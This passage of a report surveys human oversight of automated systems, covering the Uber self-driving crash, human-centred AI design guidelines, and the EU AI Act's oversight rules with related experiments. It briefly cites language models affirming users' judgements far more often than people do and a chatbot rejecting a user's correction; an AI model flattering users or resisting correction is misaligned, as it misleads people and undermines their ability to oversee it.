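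Elish wrote about the Uber crash before the NTSB finished its investigation, but the court case fits her prediction in one respect, because only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the prosecutor Sheila Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

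According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor argued at sentencing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The argument is serious because Uber had prohibited phone use and given her three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. She could not repair the software or restore the second operator, but she could have watched the road. Excusing operators whenever a machine was badly designed would also give them less reason to pay attention to the machines that most need supervision.

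Her lawyers replied that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put only one operator in each car. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB, however, concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her plea meant that no jury had to decide which account was right.

It's also uncertain how much an attentive operator could have done. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis, which emphasised how poorly people supervise automation. The NTSB based its estimate of two to four seconds partly on where an attentive driver would look. But Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who saw Herzberg would first have had to judge that the car would not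 brake, which would have taken some of that time.

The moral crumple zone describes who was punished for Herzberg's death better than who was responsible. Vasquez had enough control to share responsibility, because even a late reaction might have slowed the car. Uber was responsible for a design in which one person could cause a death by looking away for five seconds, and it knew from its own checks that operators used their phones.

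Robodebt placed the burden on people with even less control. The penalty implied that they had failed to report their income, although the department had no proof.

### Unseen successes and untested designs

Investigators seldom write about harm that an overseer prevented. Suppose the operators of a test fleet face 100 situations in which a car would otherwise hit someone. If they prevent 99 of the collisions, there will be one report about an operator who failed, and if they prevent only 80, there will be 20. Each report might look much the same in either case, so someone who read only one could not tell whether the fleet's oversight was good or bad.

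Uber's records show how this selection works. They list 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 involving test cars that were driving themselves. In one, an oncoming vehicle was in the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the case probably would not have been listed if the test car had not hit the parked car.

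Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. That figure doesn't measure how well oversight worked, because most trips may have given the operators nothing to correct. Uber asked operators to mark on a tablet whether each takeover had been critical. Counting the critical takeovers and simulating what the car would have done without them would have been a first step towards a success rate for oversight.

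A single crash also cannot show which design would be safest overall. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three. In Uber's simulation of its revised software, the car also avoided the crash. These results are good evidence that automatic braking could have saved her, although Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

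But the simulations covered only one emergency, and Uber had limited braking because of false alarms on ordinary trips. In 25 of the 37 other incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, and more sudden braking could have caused more of these collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop.

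It is harder to simulate whether a second operator would have kept Vasquez's eyes on the road. Two people may keep each other alert, or each may rely on the other. Uber could have tested this before it removed the second operator by randomly assigning one or two people to each car and using its existing cameras to measure how often the driver looked away.

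## Surveys and interviews with the people who design AI

Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the operator in Tempe had to make up for that decision. Supporters of human-centred AI expect a focus on people to change such decisions before a system is used. The evidence comes mostly from designers' own accounts, and almost none of it compares similar teams with and without the approach.

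### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

The best-known tool for human-centred design of AI is a list of rules from Microsoft, published in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). The team collected 168 candidate rules from companies' guidance, public articles and research papers, and grouped them into 35 ideas. They dropped any that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too narrow or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each rule in 13 products, and merged, split and removed rules until they had 18.

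The guidelines cover a user's first contact with a system, ordinary use, mistakes, and changes over time. One guideline for first contact is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do." One for mistakes is "Support efficient correction", and one for changes over time is "Notify users about changes."

Amershi's team then asked 49 people with experience in human-computer interaction to test the guidelines on 20 popular products, such as voice assistants and music recommenders. Each tester spent about an hour checking one product against each guideline. Together they found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products often failed to explain why they had done something. Testers found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear. One thought a navigation app could hardly be biased, while another noticed that it assumed every walker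 was healthy.

This test showed that practitioners could understand most of the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but it didn't measure whether following them helps anyone. The method also favoured rules that a tester can see working on a screen. Two early candidates were to let users know when to take control and to hand over to a person where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and merged both into "Scope services when in doubt". That may suit shopping sites and email, but those two rules would be among the most important on the list for the operator of a test car.

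Google and Apple published guidance on human-AI interaction similar to Microsoft's. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its guidelines.

### Fictional products that follow or break a guideline

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports 18 experiments, one for each of Microsoft's guidelines, with 1,300 online workers. Each person read descriptions of two fictional office products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. In one experiment, both products coached people rehearsing a presentation. One displayed a list of what it would comment on, such as speed and filler words, and the other only a general promise to improve the user's style.

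Two of the experiments failed because the descriptions did not make the difference noticeable. In the other 16, people generally rated the product that followed the guideline as more useful and better to use, according to *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which draws on the same experiments. Some people preferred the product that broke the guideline, most often because of concerns about privacy or trust. Privacy concerns make sense for a guideline such as "Learn from user behavior", since a product has to record what people do to learn from it.

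Because the paired products were otherwise identical, this comparison is better evidence about the guidelines than designers' opinions are. But nobody used either product, and ratings can be misleading. In the experiment on cognitive forcing, when the AI was wrong, people did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more.

Li and colleagues also varied the quality of the AI, with some participants reading that both products worked well "most of the time" and others that they worked well only "sometimes". In most of the experiments, they found no sign that this changed the guideline's effect, but each experiment aimed for only about 65 participants and could easily have missed a difference. If following a guideline improves people's opinion of a poor product as much as their opinion of a good one, it could add to overreliance.

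### Google's People + AI Guidebook

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* has six chapters, on user needs, data, users' mental models, explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. It also has design examples, case studies and workshop material. Google's *Workshop Facilitator's Guide* contains an agenda for up to two days, in which a team starts by finding opportunities for AI and ends by reviewing its own solutions.

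Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 people who had used the Guidebook, mainly designers and product managers, from 23 teams at 14 organisations. Many used it to educate and persuade colleagues as well as to design products. They gave talks based on it, ran workshops with engineers, and cited it when data scientists doubted their findings. Eleven of the teams had written their own guidelines, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. One product manager explained that a recommendation is stronger when it is "tied to this guideline or principle" than when it sounds like personal taste.

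In the clearest case of a changed goal, data scientists on a search product had been trying to predict when all the relevant results had loaded, so that the search could stop. Research with users showed that they cared only about the first three results, so a more accurate prediction would have improved the team's score without helping anyone. The user research exposed this mistake, though, and a team can do such research without a guidebook. Several other people recalled projects that had failed or ended early, and wished they had spent more time defining the problem.

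Most of those interviewed thought the Guidebook had improved their products, but several said they had trouble measuring the improvement. The sample also favours the Guidebook, because everyone in it had chosen to use it and 16 of the 31 worked at Google, which funded the study. Two of the researchers had helped to develop the Guidebook, although they did not conduct the interviews. The study is therefore good evidence of how people who choose to use such guidance apply it, but it can't show how much difference the guidance makes.

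### When designers join a project

Earlier research reviewed by Yildirim and colleagues found that designers rarely help choose the problem an AI project will address and mostly join near the end, when the remaining task is to present the system's output to users. The interviews fit this account. One designer said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", which left little chance to ask whether the product needed it. Only three of the 20 designers and researchers not in lead roles had helped collect the original training data. Most people learned about serious problems during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive.

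A designer who joins after the model is trained can rewrite a warning or add an "undo" button. Changing the model's predictions would require reworking the data, and few managers will pay for that a month before launch.

The usual division of labour in software, in which designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, adds to the problem. With AI, designers can't specify a sensible screen until they know what kinds of mistakes the model makes, and engineers can't choose the training data well until they know what users need. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, found that practitioners get around this by improvising ways to share technical details that each side would normally keep to itself. For example, an engineer might show a designer a sample of the model's errors instead of an accuracy figure.

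These interviews took place before most companies began building products on ready-made language models. A designer can now change such a product's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, so joining a project late may matter less. But the designer still has no part in training the model, and often none in deciding to use one.

Recent studies of designers mostly cover topics other than their influence over AI products. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) surveyed 337 designers from 40 countries and regions about tools they use in their own work, such as ChatGPT, and classed 280 of them (83%) as users of AI tools. It recruited through professional networks and online groups, which may attract people keen on new tools. In workshops for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), designers wrote questions about the AI in their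 own workplaces and discussed when to raise them. Participants in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) drafted ideas for AI products around chosen values. The sessions left little time to reconsider those values once they began to conflict, and no product managers or data scientists were present to argue for other priorities.

### Participatory design

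In participatory design, the people a system will affect help set its goal. This gives them more power than a usability test, in which they comment on something designers have already chosen. The practice grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s, in which trade unions and researchers worked together to give workers a say over computers in their workplaces. Xu similarly argues that developers should create AI "with" people as well as "for" them.

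Developers built many electronic health record systems with little input from doctors, and the unintended consequences contributed to burnout. Verghese, Shah and Harrington (2018) argued that AI developers should learn from this experience in *What This Computer Needs Is a Physician*, a two-page commentary in the medical journal JAMA, according to Fierce Healthcare.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further than consultation by making participants' values part of the calculation itself. They worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they would weigh factors such as distance and poverty, and the system counted the models' outputs as votes on where each donation should go. On past donations, it would have sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without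 making deliveries less efficient. However, the participants had not made the decision to build an allocation program.

Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people about a system without letting them help decide whether to build it or what it should do.

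### A triage tool designed around the nurse's task

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool for its emergency department, where triage nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care. One team starts by focusing on model accuracy. Another spends several shifts watching the nurses and finds that they rank new arrivals well but can't also monitor 40 people in the waiting room.

| Decision | Starting from model accuracy | Starting from the nurse's task |
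|---|---|---|
| Problem | Predict the urgency level a nurse would give each new arrival | Find waiting patients who are getting worse |
| Data | Past arrivals and the levels nurses gave them | Repeated measurements during the wait, and records of who later needed emergency treatment |
| Error costs | Every mistake counts the same | Missing a patient who is getting worse counts far more than a needless check |
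| Interface | A number from one to five | A short list of patients to check, with the readings that have changed |
| Test | Agreement with nurses' past decisions | How soon nurses reach patients who are getting worse, with and without the tool |

The second team may find that the hospital has never recorded repeated measurements for people in the waiting room. The team would then have to start collecting them, which it can do only if it talks to nurses before training a model.

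Weighting errors by their seriousness can reverse the choice of model. Suppose 200 patients a day pass through the waiting room and four of them get worse. A program that never raises an alert is right about 196 patients, or 98%. A second program flags three of the four, along with 20 patients who are fine, so it is right about 179, or 89.5%. The first program is more accurate, even though it is useless. But if the nurses consider one missed patient as bad as 50 needless checks, the first program's errors are as bad as 200 needless checks a day, and the second program's are as bad as 70. At two minutes each, the second program's 23 alerts would take up 46 minutes of nursing time a day, and the nurses can tell the team whether they have that time.

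The interface can rely on the nurse to verify an alert by looking at the patient. It needs to show which reading changed and let the nurse dismiss an alert with one tap while treating someone else. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test AI features with people before launch, when the team can still change the model. After launch, the hospital could use the tool on randomly chosen shifts. It should also measure whether new arrivals wait longer because the nurse is busy checking other patients.

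The calculation doesn't require a philosophy. Machine-learning textbooks already explain how to give some errors more weight, and CollabLLM's developers changed their training target without involving any users. But somebody has to learn from nurses which errors matter and that the difficulty lies in the waiting room. The example is invented to make the contrast clear. A real team might find that nurses did want help with new arrivals, or that hiring another nurse would do more good than either tool.

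### A maturity model for organisations

Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, propose that organisations rate themselves on five levels. Their many criteria include the part that users play:

| Level | Users' part in AI projects | One of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Projects start without them | Share of people trained in human-centred AI |
| 2. Developing | Interviews or surveys for some projects | Differences in outcomes between groups |
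| 3. Defined | A standard part of the process | Results of usability tests |
| 4. Managed | Involved throughout a system's life | Results of ethics audits |
| 5. Optimizing | Help to design systems | Number of product changes made after feedback |

To move up, an organisation redesigns its technology and its jobs together, an idea from the older school of sociotechnical design. Managers, staff, customers and outside experts meet in a "design lab", usually for two or three two-week periods, and decide which tasks to give to AI.

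Some of the measures track outcomes for people, such as whether users complete their tasks. Many others count activity, such as training courses, compliance checks and steps completed. A company could score well on the activity measures without changing a product. The number of changes made after feedback is even harder to interpret, because a bad first version needs more changes.

Winby and Xu present two case studies to illustrate the model's effectiveness. In the first, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, introduced a tool that suggested appointment lengths and let staff change them, and scheduling became 18% more accurate. In the second, IBM gave managers predictions about which employees might leave, with explanations they could question. The sources cited for the cases date from 2023 and 2022, before the model was published. Both cases are at level 2, so they could not show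 that a higher level brings better results.

The source for the Mayo Clinic figure is doubtful too. Winby and Xu cite a nine-page JAMA article from 2023 by Verghese, Shah and Harrington. The JAMA article by these three with the same main title is the two-page commentary from 2018, which is unlikely to contain results from a scheduling tool. The 18% figure is not evidence for the model until someone traces it to its origin.

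Winby and Xu report no other test. Xu co-wrote *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review that calls for the model to include measurable indicators of human values. The review also acknowledges that the field lacks long-term data on effects such as deskilling, and that the merging of disciplines it calls for remains largely conceptual.

### Criticisms of human-centred design

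Critics argue that the label "human-centred" takes no effort to adopt. Winby and Xu list Google's AI ethics board as an example of good governance. But Google dissolved the outside council it announced in March 2019 little more than a week later, after employees objected to some of its members.

A published principle gives staff something to cite against a bad decision, as the product manager in Yildirim's study did, but the benefit depends on managers who listen. In the preparatory interviews for *RAI Guidelines* (2023), which turned 22 guidelines on responsible AI into an interactive tool, practitioners found it hard to judge how well their own systems met the guidelines. If the people who build a system struggle to judge this, its customers are unlikely to be able to check the label.

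A better reply would be evidence that teams using these methods build better products than similar teams that don't. None of the studies described here provides it. Li and colleagues compared descriptions of products, Yildirim and colleagues interviewed only people who used the Guidebook, and Lee and colleagues had no second team building the same system without participants. A large company with dozens of AI teams could test this by giving the Guidebook workshop to a random half of them first. Outside testers who didn't know which teams had taken part could then compare the products. Comparing companies that use the methods with companies that don't wouldn't be enough, because the adopters may also have more money and better designers.

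Another criticism is that teams consult users too late to alter the goal. The evidence on when designers join supports this. Google's Guidebook begins with user needs, but some of the people Yildirim and colleagues interviewed wanted help even earlier, with finding problems that AI could solve. A few had made their own charts of what AI can do, so that designers and product managers could suggest realistic uses. Early consultation also has limits. One researcher found that asking users where they wanted machine intelligence didn't work, and proposed looking for the painful parts of their work instead. Several teams now start from user needs and available models at the same time and look for a match. This is practical, but a team that starts with a model is unlikely to decide against using one.

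A focus on users can also neglect everyone else a system affects. The patients in the waiting room never use the triage tool, and the cocktail servers never operated the casino's automated bar. Most definitions of human-centred AI include people like these, but the practical tools reflect this poorly. Microsoft's guidelines are mostly about the user. Testers found the two guidelines most relevant to other people, on social norms and bias, the least clear, and some said they had trouble imagining norms other than their own.

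Developers and governments also use public surveys to reach people who aren't users. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed 44 papers based on such surveys and ran a pilot in six countries. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they can answer only the questions the researchers thought to ask. Participatory design lets people raise their own questions, but only a few can take part, and somebody has to choose them. Including everyone wouldn't remove disagreement. Nurses might want fewer alerts because each one interrupts their work, while patients would probably accept many needless checks to avoid one missed emergency, and the hospital would still have to decide between them.

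## Laws that require human oversight and studies of their effect

Companies can ignore design guidelines, but European law has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone since the 1990s. From December 2027, it will also require a competent person to oversee many AI systems. Nobody can yet measure the effect of these newer duties, so researchers have instead tested the assumption behind them, that people who can correct an AI system will use that power well.

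### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank that lets a model refuse loans by itself would normally need to qualify for an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent. Even then, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review the decision.

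European regulators quoted in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) expect oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In their view, a bank could not avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk confirm every refusal without reading the file. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

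### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. Under the first, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and lets providers build the measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The fourth lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

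| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example: a loan officer who uses a credit score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | She knows that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers, and notices if refusals suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that months of good scores may make her check less |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what risk of default a score of 620 represents |
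| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can grant a loan despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the scoring and assess applications by hand |

The list doesn't require the officer to approve each decision, so a bank could comply with Article 14 by having a human on the loop instead of in it. Point (b) requires only awareness. Training didn't stop the doctors in Pakistan from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to help much.

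The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The checks must be separate because, as with pooled diagnoses, a second person who copies the first adds no information. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in such work can lead to an arrest.

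Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

### The delayed timetable

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the present dates:

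| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay in requiring human oversight to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also exempts systems already in use when the requirement starts to apply to them, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid the oversight requirement in Article 14 indefinitely. Public authorities don't get this exemption and have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

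The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only gained time. But the delay gives regulators a chance to find out what effective oversight requires before they enforce it.

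### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that people will catch the errors.

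The Wisconsin Supreme Court made this assumption in 2016, in Eric Loomis's case. It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, yet the court was worried about scores doing so.

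The next premise of Green's argument is that people don't catch errors reliably. Green cites police in London who believed that a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were, and American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The average results of laboratory experiments support this premise too, but there are exceptions. Green mentions child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow faulty scores. In the later Wisconsin bail trial, judges were generally more accurate than the scores alone would have been. Green's argument requires only that governments can't assume oversight works, and the evidence shows this, though it does not show that oversight always fails.

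Green concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had chosen the system, so this was another moral crumple zone. The case shows officials using human oversight to defend an algorithm after it failed, but it is weaker evidence that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, because Detroit might have bought the system anyway.

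### The burden of proof

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, starting with a report on whether the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone, while people would make decisions that need a lot of judgement if the algorithm was untrustworthy. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

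The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to the kind of staff the agency employs. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring its staff's decisions afterwards.

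Green asks for proof that an algorithm helps but not for proof that officials do well without it. If officials make worse decisions without it, people are harmed while the agency gathers its evidence. The agency could reduce this problem by including a group of officials without the algorithm in its experiments and publishing that group's errors too.

*Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, argues for keeping people involved because oversight also serves accountability and empathy. Experiments that count errors don't measure these benefits, though an official who never changes a decision can't provide much accountability.

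Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence and want the law to require tests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that people have corrected mistakes by self-driving cars and wrong advice in child welfare. But in the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For a loan officer, a checklist can confirm that she has an override button, and an experiment can count how many wrong refusals she reverses. Many companies would now struggle even with the checklist. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, they tend to present an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

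### Four conditions for effective oversight

Testing whether oversight is effective requires a definition of "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn against dismissing oversight before settling on one. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

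Suppose the loan officer receives an application from a hotel worker who earns most of his income in summer. The bank's model has wrongly classified his winter months without income as unemployment and given him a low score.

A human overseer has causal power if she can change what happens. A loan officer has it if the bank pays out the loans she approves. She lacks it if head office automatically reverses every approval below a certain score, which makes her "approve" button what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

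Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to act. She needs to see the worker's payslips as well as his score, and to know that the model handles seasonal income badly. Research on lending by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases like this one. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which is where the error begins in this case.

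Self-control means that the officer can choose an action and carry it out. She lacks it if she is exhausted, or if her job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive. She may also have too little time to read the payslips, like the clerk with 96 seconds for each decision, and then she lacks epistemic access as well.

The officer has fitting intentions if she wants to prevent wrongful refusals while giving proper weight to the bank's interests. Her pay could undermine this if she loses part of her bonus when a borrower defaults but nothing when she turns away a good customer, because refusing the hotel worker is then the safe choice for her. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, whereas the powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power, and the requirements to understand and interpret it correspond to epistemic access.

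Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On this view, a bank that denies an officer the time or power to act can't make her responsible just by naming her as the overseer. People's own sense of responsibility seems to work similarly. In an experiment for *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than participants who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops on oversight design, adds that satisfying work may encourage good intentions, though designers can't stop someone who means harm.

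The conditions are more useful for finding what is missing than for proving that oversight works. The officer needs "sufficient" knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient, because it varies between uses. If she misses the error, we can always conclude afterwards that her knowledge was insufficient. To find out whether her oversight works, a regulator would still have to give her cases with known errors and count how many she catches.

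### An experiment on discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay.

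The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI or with a "generic" one. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality, while the generic AI used them in its predictions, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. Participants saw how much weight the AI gave each characteristic, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

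Participants were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. They followed the recommendations 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. That figure alone is weak evidence of the AI's influence, since a person who picks one of two applicants at random will agree with a recommendation about half the time. A more informative comparison between the groups showed that overseers did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination, and that the fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. Overseers sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences, so human oversight can reintroduce discrimination that developers have removed.

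The participants had the power to override the AI and had been told about the bias, so of the four conditions, their intentions may have been the weak point. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, so fairness could cost them money. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants said that in their jobs, too, they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

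The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the random assignment can't show whether overseers reduced its discrimination. The participants also judged strangers in a short online task, with no employer or regulator checking for bias. Still, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from the University of Washington, where 528 people choosing between job candidates mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI advice.

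The Joint Research Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system. This would include fairer software, guidelines on overriding it, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own biases. Monitoring seems especially important, because an officer who sees one application at a time can't tell whether she refuses more women than equally qualified men.

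### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to override an AI system but does not protect those who do. In November 2026, Axios warned in a headline that "Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy". Earlier experiments in which Americans judged imaginary malpractice cases suggest that doctors do face this risk.

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve people's judgement of the doctor.

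Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. But when participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, 49% sided with the patient.

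This gives radiologists a reason to accept alarms they believe are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 50 of the alarms are false. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 49 of them spares 49 patients further tests, but if she also dismisses one real bleed, that case reaches court. Accepting all 100 alarms would be safer for her, but not for the patients who have needless tests. Judgements about short written cases may not predict real verdicts, since jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. European liability rules also differ. Still, the results suggest that a simple remedy would be to record an AI's rate of false alarms and make sure courts see it.

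Even without a lawsuit, employers can discourage overseers from disagreeing with an AI. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. An employer that wants honest oversight could instead ask for a short explanation in a random sample of cases, whether or not the overseer agreed with the AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems themselves can penalise the people meant to override them, because a chatbot may reject a correction and force its user to start over.

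### Relationships around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In her view, professionals develop their expertise by dealing with other people, so the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers and to the people it affects.

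The loan officer might learn from a colleague how hotel contracts work. She could tell the developers that the model mishandles seasonal income, and they could correct it for every applicant so she wouldn't have to override it case by case. The hotel worker could explain his winter months if she asked.

Banks worries that AI will weaken the first of these relationships. A precise-looking score or a fluent answer can make a professional feel no need to consult anyone. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and suggests that professionals who get used to this will become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues.

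Her essay proposes a theory without testing it, and the 49% figure is about chatbots, so it is weak evidence about credit scores. But the theory fits some documented failures of oversight. The tutors in Germany could not tell whether their feedback reached anyone who would act on it. Many people who received Robodebt letters knew what they had earned but had no official to tell.

The AI Act already supports some of these relationships. Deployers must inform the provider if they find that a system presents a risk, and must tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. The duty to give overseers "support" could also cover time to consult colleagues, though the Act doesn't mention this.
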